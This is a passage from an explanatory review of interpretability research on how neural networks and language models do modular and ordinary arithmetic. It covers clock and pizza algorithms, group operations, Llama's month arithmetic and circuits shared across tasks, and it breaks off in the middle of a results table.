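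The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights, because the general algorithm needs smaller weights than a list of memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, these networks didn't generalise at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Researchers used this explanation to predict, correctly, that a network can also lose its general solution when training continues on too few examples.

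### Clock or pizza?

A small design change can apparently lead a network to learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation method the clock. It has to multiply features of a by features of b, which attention makes easy. When they fixed the attention to weight all tokens equally, the network learned addition modulo 59 by a different method, which they call the pizza.

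The pizza method averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. Seen from the centre, this point lies either halfway between a and b or in exactly the opposite direction. Doubling its angle gives the angle of a + b in both cases. Neurons can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For one frequency, the resulting score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

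The first factor is the distance of the averaged point from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. If a and b lie opposite each other, that distance is zero and the method fails. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 7 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1.

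The network with fixed attention had this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with only one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. They then varied the strength of attention in many networks. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock, those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza, and some appeared to combine the two.

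Many networks didn't fit either description. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% had number representations that Zhong and colleagues counted as circular, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. But their strict threshold required the four main directions of variation to match perfect waves to within 0.5% on average, so a network with one clean circle and one blurred circle would fail.

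In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the division into clocks and pizzas. They re-examined networks published by Zhong and colleagues, analysing all the neurons that share a frequency as a group instead of one at a time. In both kinds of network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc that the pizza method's averaging step would produce. They conclude that the clock circuit Zhong and colleagues described does not occur naturally. However, Zhong and colleagues had found the clearest differences between the two kinds in the final scores, so networks that start from the same disc might still process it differently afterwards.

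Researchers agree on the network's input representation (the circles) and output representation (the final sum of cosines), but they disagree about the step in between. Its algorithm is therefore still in dispute, even though the network has only one layer and one task.

### From clocks to card shuffles

Clock addition is an example of a group, which is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them to get another member. One member changes nothing (adding 0), every member has a partner that undoes it, and when three members are combined in order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order usually matters for rearrangements, unlike for addition.

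Do networks learn one algorithm for both groups? Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one that works for any finite group. The network turns each member a into a matrix ρ(a), a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices matches combining two members. It multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each candidate c by

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace works out as 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found would be a special case.

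Chughtai and colleagues examined networks of two designs trained on seven groups and found signs of this algorithm in all of them. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights often differed in which sets of matrices they used, and how many. They concluded that networks share a family of solutions, but which solution each one finds is partly arbitrary.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with rearrangements of five and six cards and found a different algorithm. It relies on cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the full one. For example, the rearrangements that leave the fifth card in place form a smaller group, and those that move the fifth card to the front form one of its cosets.

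In the networks that Stander and colleagues trained, almost every neuron responded the same way to all members of a coset. A typical neuron receives one number for each of the two rearrangements, and these numbers cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement puts a particular card in a particular place. Checking the 25 combinations of card and place is enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

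The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they share much of their mathematics. In this example, any function that is constant on the cosets is also a combination of entries from only two of the sets of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues describe (one of them trivial). A search for those matrices would therefore find them even in a network that only sorts rearrangements into cosets. Removing the matching patterns would also harm such a network, so that test can't be used to distinguish the accounts. Stander and colleagues needed extensive work to find out why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones, and they caution against being confident in interpretations of even such simple networks.

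McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to unify all these accounts in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several small remainders can determine one larger number. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the two cosets have only one number in this range in common.

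A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, but a neuron with frequency k still responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and together they favor one answer over the rest. When the modulus was 66, which does have exact cosets, the networks tended to use those instead.

This account also explains why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen frequencies put the correct answer ahead of every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

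m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies suffice, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times as large needs only six. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in one-layer networks without learned number representations, which used nearly every frequency available.

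Whether the networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Clocks and pizzas both narrow down the answer using approximate cosets, and the card-shuffling networks may too, but even two copies of one design can differ in their individual frequencies and neurons. A broad description is easier to fit, so matching it is weaker evidence of a common mechanism. McCracken and colleagues did not test groups of complexity between clock arithmetic and rearrangements, and they present universality across all groups as a conjecture.

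### Number representations in language models

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, without being trained specifically on modular addition. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how many models represent the numbers 0 to 999, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and older systems that only assign vectors to words. In all of them, the representations had strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

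The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so finding them in different models isn't enough to show that the models discovered the same Fourier features independently. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from a model's representation of that number, scoring the classifier from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

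Several networks of about 300 million parameters were trained on the same text, and a classifier then tried to identify each number's remainder on division by 10 from the networks' representations. The classifier scored 85 on a transformer, 78 on a newer design called Gated DeltaNet, and about 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but its representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the classifier couldn't separate the groups. Similar patterns in two networks can therefore come from the statistics of the text, and are not enough to establish that both networks represent remainders in a usable form.

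The transformer's remainders depended on the context in which numbers appeared. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from another text, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, it fell to about 0. The repeating patterns remained after both changes.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had nine digits and were split into blocks of up to three, networks trained by two methods learned the same periods. This task contains modular addition, because each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from carrying. With sums up to 999, where every number is a single token, no sum wraps around, and the representations differed between training methods and even between runs.

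The learned periods also depended on the number system:

| Base | Factors | Remainders the classifier could read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | On division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | On division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | None |

The Chinese remainder theorem may explain this. In base 10, the last digit of a sum follows from two smaller sums, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. If the digit is odd and leaves remainder 3 on division by 5, it can only be 3. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. Base 16 doesn't split, because 2, 4 and 8 share factors, and the remainders on division by 2 and by 8 don't determine the one on division by 16. Three bases are a small sample, but the contrast between 15 and 16 is hard to attribute to the size of the base. The contrast suggests that these networks learn similar representations when the task breaks down into the same parts.

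### One network, several problems

All these comparisons test whether different networks find the same algorithm, whereas reuse of structure requires one network to use the same algorithm for different problems. Two people who learn about rates separately may both solve the tank problem the same way without either seeing that the method also works for the walkers.

Multiplication modulo a prime is a natural second problem because, for nonzero numbers, it can be turned into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying the 96 nonzero numbers modulo 97 is likewise equivalent to adding hours on a 96-hour clock. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), all ten networks trained on multiplication modulo 97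 eventually generalised. Each learned only multiplication, so they provide no evidence of reuse.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) describes a network that learned three operations modulo 97 at once, with shared layers and a separate output for each operation. It generalised on addition after 17,900 training steps, on multiplication after 24,800, and on x² + y² after 30,500. The later operations may have built on the earlier ones, or they may just have been harder to learn. Networks that learned one of these operations alone needed fewer than 5,000 steps, so there is no sign that sharing saved time, although the training settings may have differed. Addition modulo 97 uses a 97-hour clock and multiplication uses a 96-hour one, so the network couldn't have used exactly the same circles for both.

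Researchers can also test whether part of a trained network is useful for a new task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze the layers of networks trained on modular addition and trained only a new output layer to subtract. Networks that had grokked addition did better on unseen subtractions than networks that hadn't. Networks trained to combine rearrangements showed the same difference when the new task required undoing one rearrangement first. The general solution evidently produced representations that suit related problems. But the researchers supplied and trained the new output layer, so the experiments don't show that a network would reuse these representations on its own.

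The cleanest test uses problems with identical mathematical structure. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no symbols in common. The networks learned both languages together, but no example mixed them or linked a number in one to its counterpart in the other.

The network came to use shared internal structure for the two languages. The answers in each language varied along about eight main directions in the network's internal space, and the two sets of directions overlapped by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.2 for separately trained networks. When the researchers removed one language's directions while the network worked in the other, accuracy fell by 99 percentage points, whereas removing directions taken from a different network had almost no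 effect.

But the network represented the same number differently in each language. The direction for the answer 5 in one language was unrelated to the direction for 5 in the other, and the average cosine between matching answers was 0.015. Reading an answer computed in one language with the other's output symbols gave the correct number 1.1% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Addition alone doesn't determine which numbers in the two languages correspond. Doubling every number modulo 7, for example, keeps every sum correct, so 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4. Modulo 113, there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers that keep all the sums correct, and a network can add perfectly in both languages under any of them. Other operations rule some of these out. Subtraction determines which number corresponds to zero, because a − a is always 0. Choosing the larger of two numbers depends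 on their order, so combining that task with addition determines all the correspondences.

Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 networks on each set of operations. They then taught each network a new yes-or-no task, such as whether a sum is 0, in one language and tested it in the other. Guessing on this test scores 50%.

| Operations learned first | Cosine for answer 0 | Cosine for other answers | "Is it 0?" in the other language (%) | "Is it 1?" in the other language (%) |
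|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49 | 49 |
| Addition, taught as two tasks | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49 | 55 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85 | 49 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81 | 52 |
| Addition and the larger number | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78 | 77 |

The new skill carried over only for numbers whose identity the earlier operations had fixed. Adding a second copy of the addition task made little difference, so extra practice doesn't explain the result. The match was incomplete even in the networks that learned to pick the larger number. Reading answers with the other language's symbols gave the right number only 12.5% of the time.

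These networks therefore used shared machinery for problems with different surface forms, at least when they had been trained thoroughly on both. But a new skill transferred from one problem to the other only if the network had also learned which parts of the two problems correspond, and networks learned this only when the training tasks required it.

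## Does a language model use one arithmetic mechanism for different kinds of problem?

The small networks that learned addition in two artificial languages came to use a shared mechanism for both languages, but they were trained only on addition. A language model's training text contains arithmetic in prices, dates, tables and recipes, and the model could learn a separate mechanism for each. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They gave it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as 6 + 8.

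### What the circle of months suggested

The month question is a problem in modular addition. August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 leaves remainder 2 on division by 12, so the answer is February. There was good reason to expect Llama to solve it by rotation, like the small networks, because Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the weekdays and the months in order around a circle. Each month takes up 30 degrees, so adding six months is a half turn, from August to February. The rotation gives the answer without computing 14 or taking a remainder.

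Engels and colleagues also showed that the circle affects the answer. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved a weekday or month to another position on its circle and replaced everything else in that word's vector with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. But they made the change at the weekday or month word itself, before any addition, so the test shows that the models get the day or month from the circle but doesn't show whether they add by moving around it.

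Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes count against rotation. Feucht and colleagues asked about offsets of up to two full cycles, such as 24 months.

| Task | Answer comes before the cycle restarts (%) | Answer comes after it restarts (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100 | 55.0 | 65.3 |
| Weekdays | 95.2 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Hours | 100 | 60.6 | 70.8 |
| Plain sums | – | – | 97.2 |

Llama is much worse at working out four months after November than four months after January, and its accuracy keeps falling as the sum of the month number and the offset grows. When the sum is more than 24, it gets only 31% right. If Llama computed the answer by moving around a circle, starting from November would be no harder than starting from January.

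The model also does badly when the same calculation is written in mathematical notation, as in (8 + 6) mod 12. Feucht and colleagues kept the numbers in the same range as in the calendar questions, and Llama still did worse on the notation. Engels and colleagues had seen a larger gap in Llama 3 8B, which answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly but had only trivial accuracy on plain modular addition. The two problems have the same mathematical structure, so what these models learned about months did not give them a general method for modular addition.

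### From August to 14 to February

To follow the calculation, Feucht and colleagues first had to find where the model keeps each quantity. Ordinary activation patching copies a component's whole output, which may carry several quantities at once. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in the residual stream and copies only what lies along them. If h₁ is the vector in the run they want to change and h₂ the vector in the other run, the new vector is

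h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where the columns of R are the chosen directions, at most 16 out of 4,096. Training adjusts R, and leaves the model alone, until copying has the intended effect. To find the starting month, for example, they copy from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If R captures the starting month and nothing else, Llama should answer December.

The search pointed to layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the question. Just before that layer's MLP, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time and swapping the offset worked 98% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked 85% of the time. So this MLP appears to combine the two inputs. Separate searches on weekdays, hours and plain sums pointed to the same place, although the two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate, and swapping them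 worked only about 62% and 64% of the time.

A trained search can find directions that work only for the examples used to train it. The researchers tested the directions they found on new pairs of questions, but they drew those pairs at random from the fewer than 200 month questions that Llama answers correctly. So nearly every question in the tests must also have appeared in training, paired with a different question.

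Copying between tasks is a stronger test, because nobody trained the directions to do this. Feucht and colleagues ran "6 + 8 =" and used the directions from both searches to copy the result into an unrelated month question. Llama then tended to answer February, which is the 14th month counting from January. At layer 18, the copied sum led to the right month about as often as Llama normally answers month questions correctly, and the success rate was at least 40% in all three calendar and clock tasks. The later layers can evidently convert the result of a plain sum into a month.

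They also copied in the other direction. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an arbitrary sum, Llama tended to answer 14. March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and after copying, Llama gave 3 in the first case and 15 in the second. A rotation around a circle of twelve would have erased that difference, because 3 and 15 are the same point on the circle.

This test also helps show where Llama's mistakes arise. For "twenty months after October", the model should add 10 + 20 to get 30, then convert 30 to June. When Feucht and colleagues copied from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, the correct sum came out in 63% of interventions. That is about the success rate for month questions in general, so the sum seems to be available about as often when the final answer is wrong as when it is right. Many of the mistakes must therefore arise when the model converts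 the sum to a month. Copying also fails on some questions that Llama gets right, so the other 37% of interventions don't show that it added wrongly.

The circle of months returns only after the addition. At the last token, the researchers could not reliably find it before layers 22 to 25. Llama uses ordinary addition, which ignores the period of twelve, and corrects for that afterwards. The circle had suggested instead a method specific to months, with the period built in. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the later layers turn 14 into February. That step may well be separate for months, weekdays and hours, which would help to explain why the model can't do the same thing with "mod 12".

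### Steering with circles learned from sums

The addition itself does involve circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums alone. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal values, and each of these was trained to recover the sine or cosine of 2π(a + b)/T for one period T between 1 and 150. The probes worked reliably for periods that included 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These are Fourier features like those of the small networks, and a circle of period 10 is enough to represent the last digit. The same probes revealed the same kinds of circles when Llama was working on months, weekdays and hours.

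These periods may explain an odd result of the copying experiments. When a month question should have produced 14, Llama sometimes answered 114. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. All six periods also divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle, and the model would need some other signal to distinguish them.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues changed them during month questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so moving the point on each circle to the angle for 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. On average this worked for all four tasks, although the probes had been trained only on sums. A probe can easily pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use, but changing such a pattern would not change the answer.

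However, the researchers had to put each point ten times as far from the centre of its circle as it normally lies. The results also varied between questions. The researchers could steer the model's answer to "seven months after January" to most of the intended months, but largely failed with "three months after January". So the circles influence the answer, but at their normal size they may not be enough to determine it.

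Weekdays fit less neatly. When the researchers copied from weekday questions into sums, the results were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering worked most consistently when they counted Saturday as 0. They call this messy and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the weekdays. But the two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 0 and 10 are the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which were the only ones they steered for weekdays.

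### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that do the adding. They measured how much of each MLP neuron's output pattern lies along the directions that carry the answer. For plain sums, 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixteen neurons passed this threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The researchers chose the threshold by eye, but the overlap is very unlikely to be chance, because two random sets of 16 and 28 neurons from this layer would have 0.03 neurons in common on average.

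They then switched off either these neurons or all the other MLP neurons in the layer. The scores below are for offsets within one cycle and for sums of numbers up to 100.

| Task | Unchanged (%) | Only the 28 left on (%) | The 28 switched off (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
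| Plain sums | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

In every task, turning off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy far more than turning off the thousands of others. But accuracy without the 28 stayed well above guessing, especially for hours, so other parts of the network must contribute. The 28 are also probably not the complete set for layer 18. When only these were left on, most of the new errors in plain sums involved large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

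The neurons form groups by period. Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In one neuron with period 5, for example, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. Within a group, the outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 arrow points to 2 and the period-2 arrow to "even", both correct for 22. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, Llama shifted some probability to neighbouring answers, such as an odd number when the sum was even.

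The mechanism varies somewhat between tasks. In problems about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons took the starting point mainly through one reading and the offset mainly through the other, while in plain sums all 28 mixed the two numbers in both readings.

Removing the same 28 neurons also lowers accuracy when the month question is put into a story, but accuracy varies between versions even though they share these neurons. Llama scored 81.3% on the plain version. When asked in which month someone's birthday falls, it scored 50.8%, or 34.1% without the neurons. When asked in which month a pregnant woman will give birth, it scored 18.8%, or 13.2% without them. The low score on the pregnancy version may have little to do with addition, since "She will give birth in" can continue with many words other than a month.

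These results come from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", or ask how many months lie between two dates.

### Clock, lookup table or bag of heuristics?

Earlier studies of plain arithmetic in language models gave accounts that sound quite different. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. It concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the answers that fit its pattern, and 158 gets the highest total.

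About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama3-8B to do basic arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The researchers defined the types after looking at neurons, and a match required only a 60% overlap, so the figure partly reflects their choice of categories. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems.

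Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a more unified method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100. They found that a model's representation of a number a fits a helix made of a straight line and several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

These nine values preserved most of what GPT-J uses to add. When Kantamneni and Tegmark put the fitted helix for the right number into a run with a wrong number, the score of the right answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the model's whole vector. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. They call this the clock algorithm, after the method found in small networks. But they could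 not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and the evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models. They acknowledge that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods involved.

Anthropic's researchers took a third approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features led to the answer for 36 + 59. One path uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses their last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the feature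 for 9 didn't fit this pattern, because Haiku answered 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2.

The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Anthropic's researchers explain why such a step is necessary. Each feature applies a nonlinear function to a sum of contributions from the two numbers. If f(x, y) is that sum, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature will then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The substitute network's design therefore forces the tracing to show an intermediate step of this kind, and a different tool might divide the same computation differently.

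These accounts overlap. For example, a neuron that responds when the answer is odd can be described as a heuristic or as a Fourier feature with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues classified individual neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted curves to whole representations in the same two models. Anthropic's researchers say their findings broadly agree with the bag-of-heuristics account and complement the trigonometric one. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fit both descriptions, because each follows a simple pattern and together they place the sum on six circles. They also multiply values read from the two inputs, which the clock's trigonometric formulas require, though Feucht and colleagues did not show that Llama computes those formulas exactly.

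Nikankin and colleagues still disagree that Fourier features are the whole mechanism, and the Anthropic tracing supports them. Some features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which circles of these periods don't describe. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so it can't by itself explain a neuron that responds only to answers between 150 and 180. Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests would reveal less of this because their sums were below 200, while Nikankin and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B used numbers up to 1,000.

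Language models also don't use one mechanism for all of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were unique to that operation. The helix was also less complete for some operations. In GPT-J, it achieved 95% of the effect of copying the whole vector when the task was to subtract 23, but only 66% when it was to multiply by 1.5. Across operations, the models seem to reuse a representation of numbers, and part of the mechanism that processes it, more than a complete method.

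### Addition in text that is not a sum

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in ordinary text that, unlike the questions about months and hours, includes no request for a calculation. In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 to 39 minutes, so one that begins at minute 6 should end at about minute 45. In a table of costs, each entry is about $9,000 higher than the last, and the feature is active after an entry of about $26,900.

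The most surprising case is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model has to recall roughly when the journal began and add the volume number. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Five of the features that the researchers had found in plain sums were active here, along with features for journals founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, Haiku predicted 1998 instead of 1995, so the feature affects the answer in the citation as it does in a sum.

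This is far transfer of a very small method, since the citation has no plus sign and one of the two numbers isn't in the text. But the researchers found these cases by looking through texts in which the feature was active, so they can't tell how often a model needs to add in such a text and fails to. Of the three cases, they confirmed only the citation by intervention. They also don't establish how the model recognises that it should add.

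A model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push Haiku towards answering 9, but features that detect the multiplication lead it to use the 9 to reach 27. Llama similarly uses 14 to reach February.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the tracing showed the same parallel paths as before and no sign of this procedure. A model's written explanations of how it solved two problems are therefore poor evidence of whether it used the same mechanism for both.

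### Shared parts outside arithmetic

An earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), compared the circuits that GPT2-Medium uses for two language tasks. In one, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Matthew". In the other, the model has to name the colour of one object from a short list. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most in either task, 25 (78%) mattered in both.

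GPT2-Medium always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in the first task, but it named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. In the name task, certain heads make the wrong name less likely. The same heads were active in the colour task, but they suppressed all the colours about equally. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7%. The heads could help with the colour task but did not do so without intervention, much as Gick and Holyoak's students often failed to use a relevant story without a hint.

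Two tasks can also share components just because their answers have the same form. Both tasks in Merullo and colleagues' study end with copying a word from the prompt, and the shared heads include the ones that copy it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its comparison of two yes/no tasks, which may share only the processing of the answer. This objection applies less to the month experiments, because "February" and "14" are different kinds of answer.

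In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) started with one task and then searched for others that use the same components. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of Feucht and colleagues' model, to write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word. The model almost always produces the exact length for targets of up to ten words. The researchers traced its counting to three attention heads in layer 18, which compare the current position with the target length. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, one around the middle and one right at the end, so their combined output grows as the end approaches.

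The model also counts down when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and examined where it predicted a third would end. The model stored the target length at the punctuation that closes each string. When they copied the values at that punctuation from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters into one with strings of 30 to 50, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. It also represented the stored lengths similarly for random strings, DNA sequences and sentences with a stated number of words.

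To find other uses, the researchers built probes from the output of layer 18's attention heads near the end of a sentence and ran them on 10,000 samples of text and 5,000 chats. The probes responded near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, 64-character codes, table cells and lines of haiku. These have little in common except that each has to end after a certain length.

The evidence for these further uses is weaker than for the sentences and strings. A language model summarised the texts in which the probes responded, and the researchers then picked the ones they found interesting. They did not test whether switching off the three heads changed the model's predictions when it read a tweet or a haiku. They found the same geometry of lengths and positions that others had reported for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This suggests that different models arrive at similar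 solutions, which is a separate matter from reuse within one model.

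## Do shared circuits explain which reformulations a model gets right?

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, yet it answers some wordings of the month question much better than others. Sharing a mechanism doesn't guarantee success, but it might help predict it. A model may do better on a reformulated problem the more it reuses the components it uses for the familiar version.

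### The same sums in digits and in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), De Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested this idea on 13 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Each model saw one solved example in the same format and then had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

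To find the neurons behind each answer, the researchers could have used activation patching, but that takes a separate run for every neuron, and a large model has hundreds of thousands. They used attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects at once. It compares a problem x, such as 44 + 22, with a version x′ in which the sign is flipped, 44 − 22. The score of neuron i is

sᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) · ∂M/∂aᵢ.

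aᵢ is the neuron's activity, and M measures how strongly the model favors its answer to x over its answer to x′. M is scaled to be 0 when the model reads x′ and 1 when it reads x. The derivative is how fast M rises with the neuron's activity when the model reads x′. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 on the subtraction and 3 on the addition, and each extra unit of activity raises M by 0.02. Its score is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so copying its activity from the addition into the subtraction should move the model about 4% of the way from its subtraction answer to its addition answer. The estimate assumes M changes linearly with the neuron's activity, which can be inaccurate for large changes.

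De Varda and colleagues averaged these scores over all the problems in a format and took the top 1% of neurons as that format's circuit. They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The average overlap (J) between the digit and English circuits was 0.145, which means that they shared about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. For two sets of equal size, the fraction of neurons they share is s = 2J / (1 + J).

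| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Jaccard overlap with digit circuit | Neurons shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – | – |
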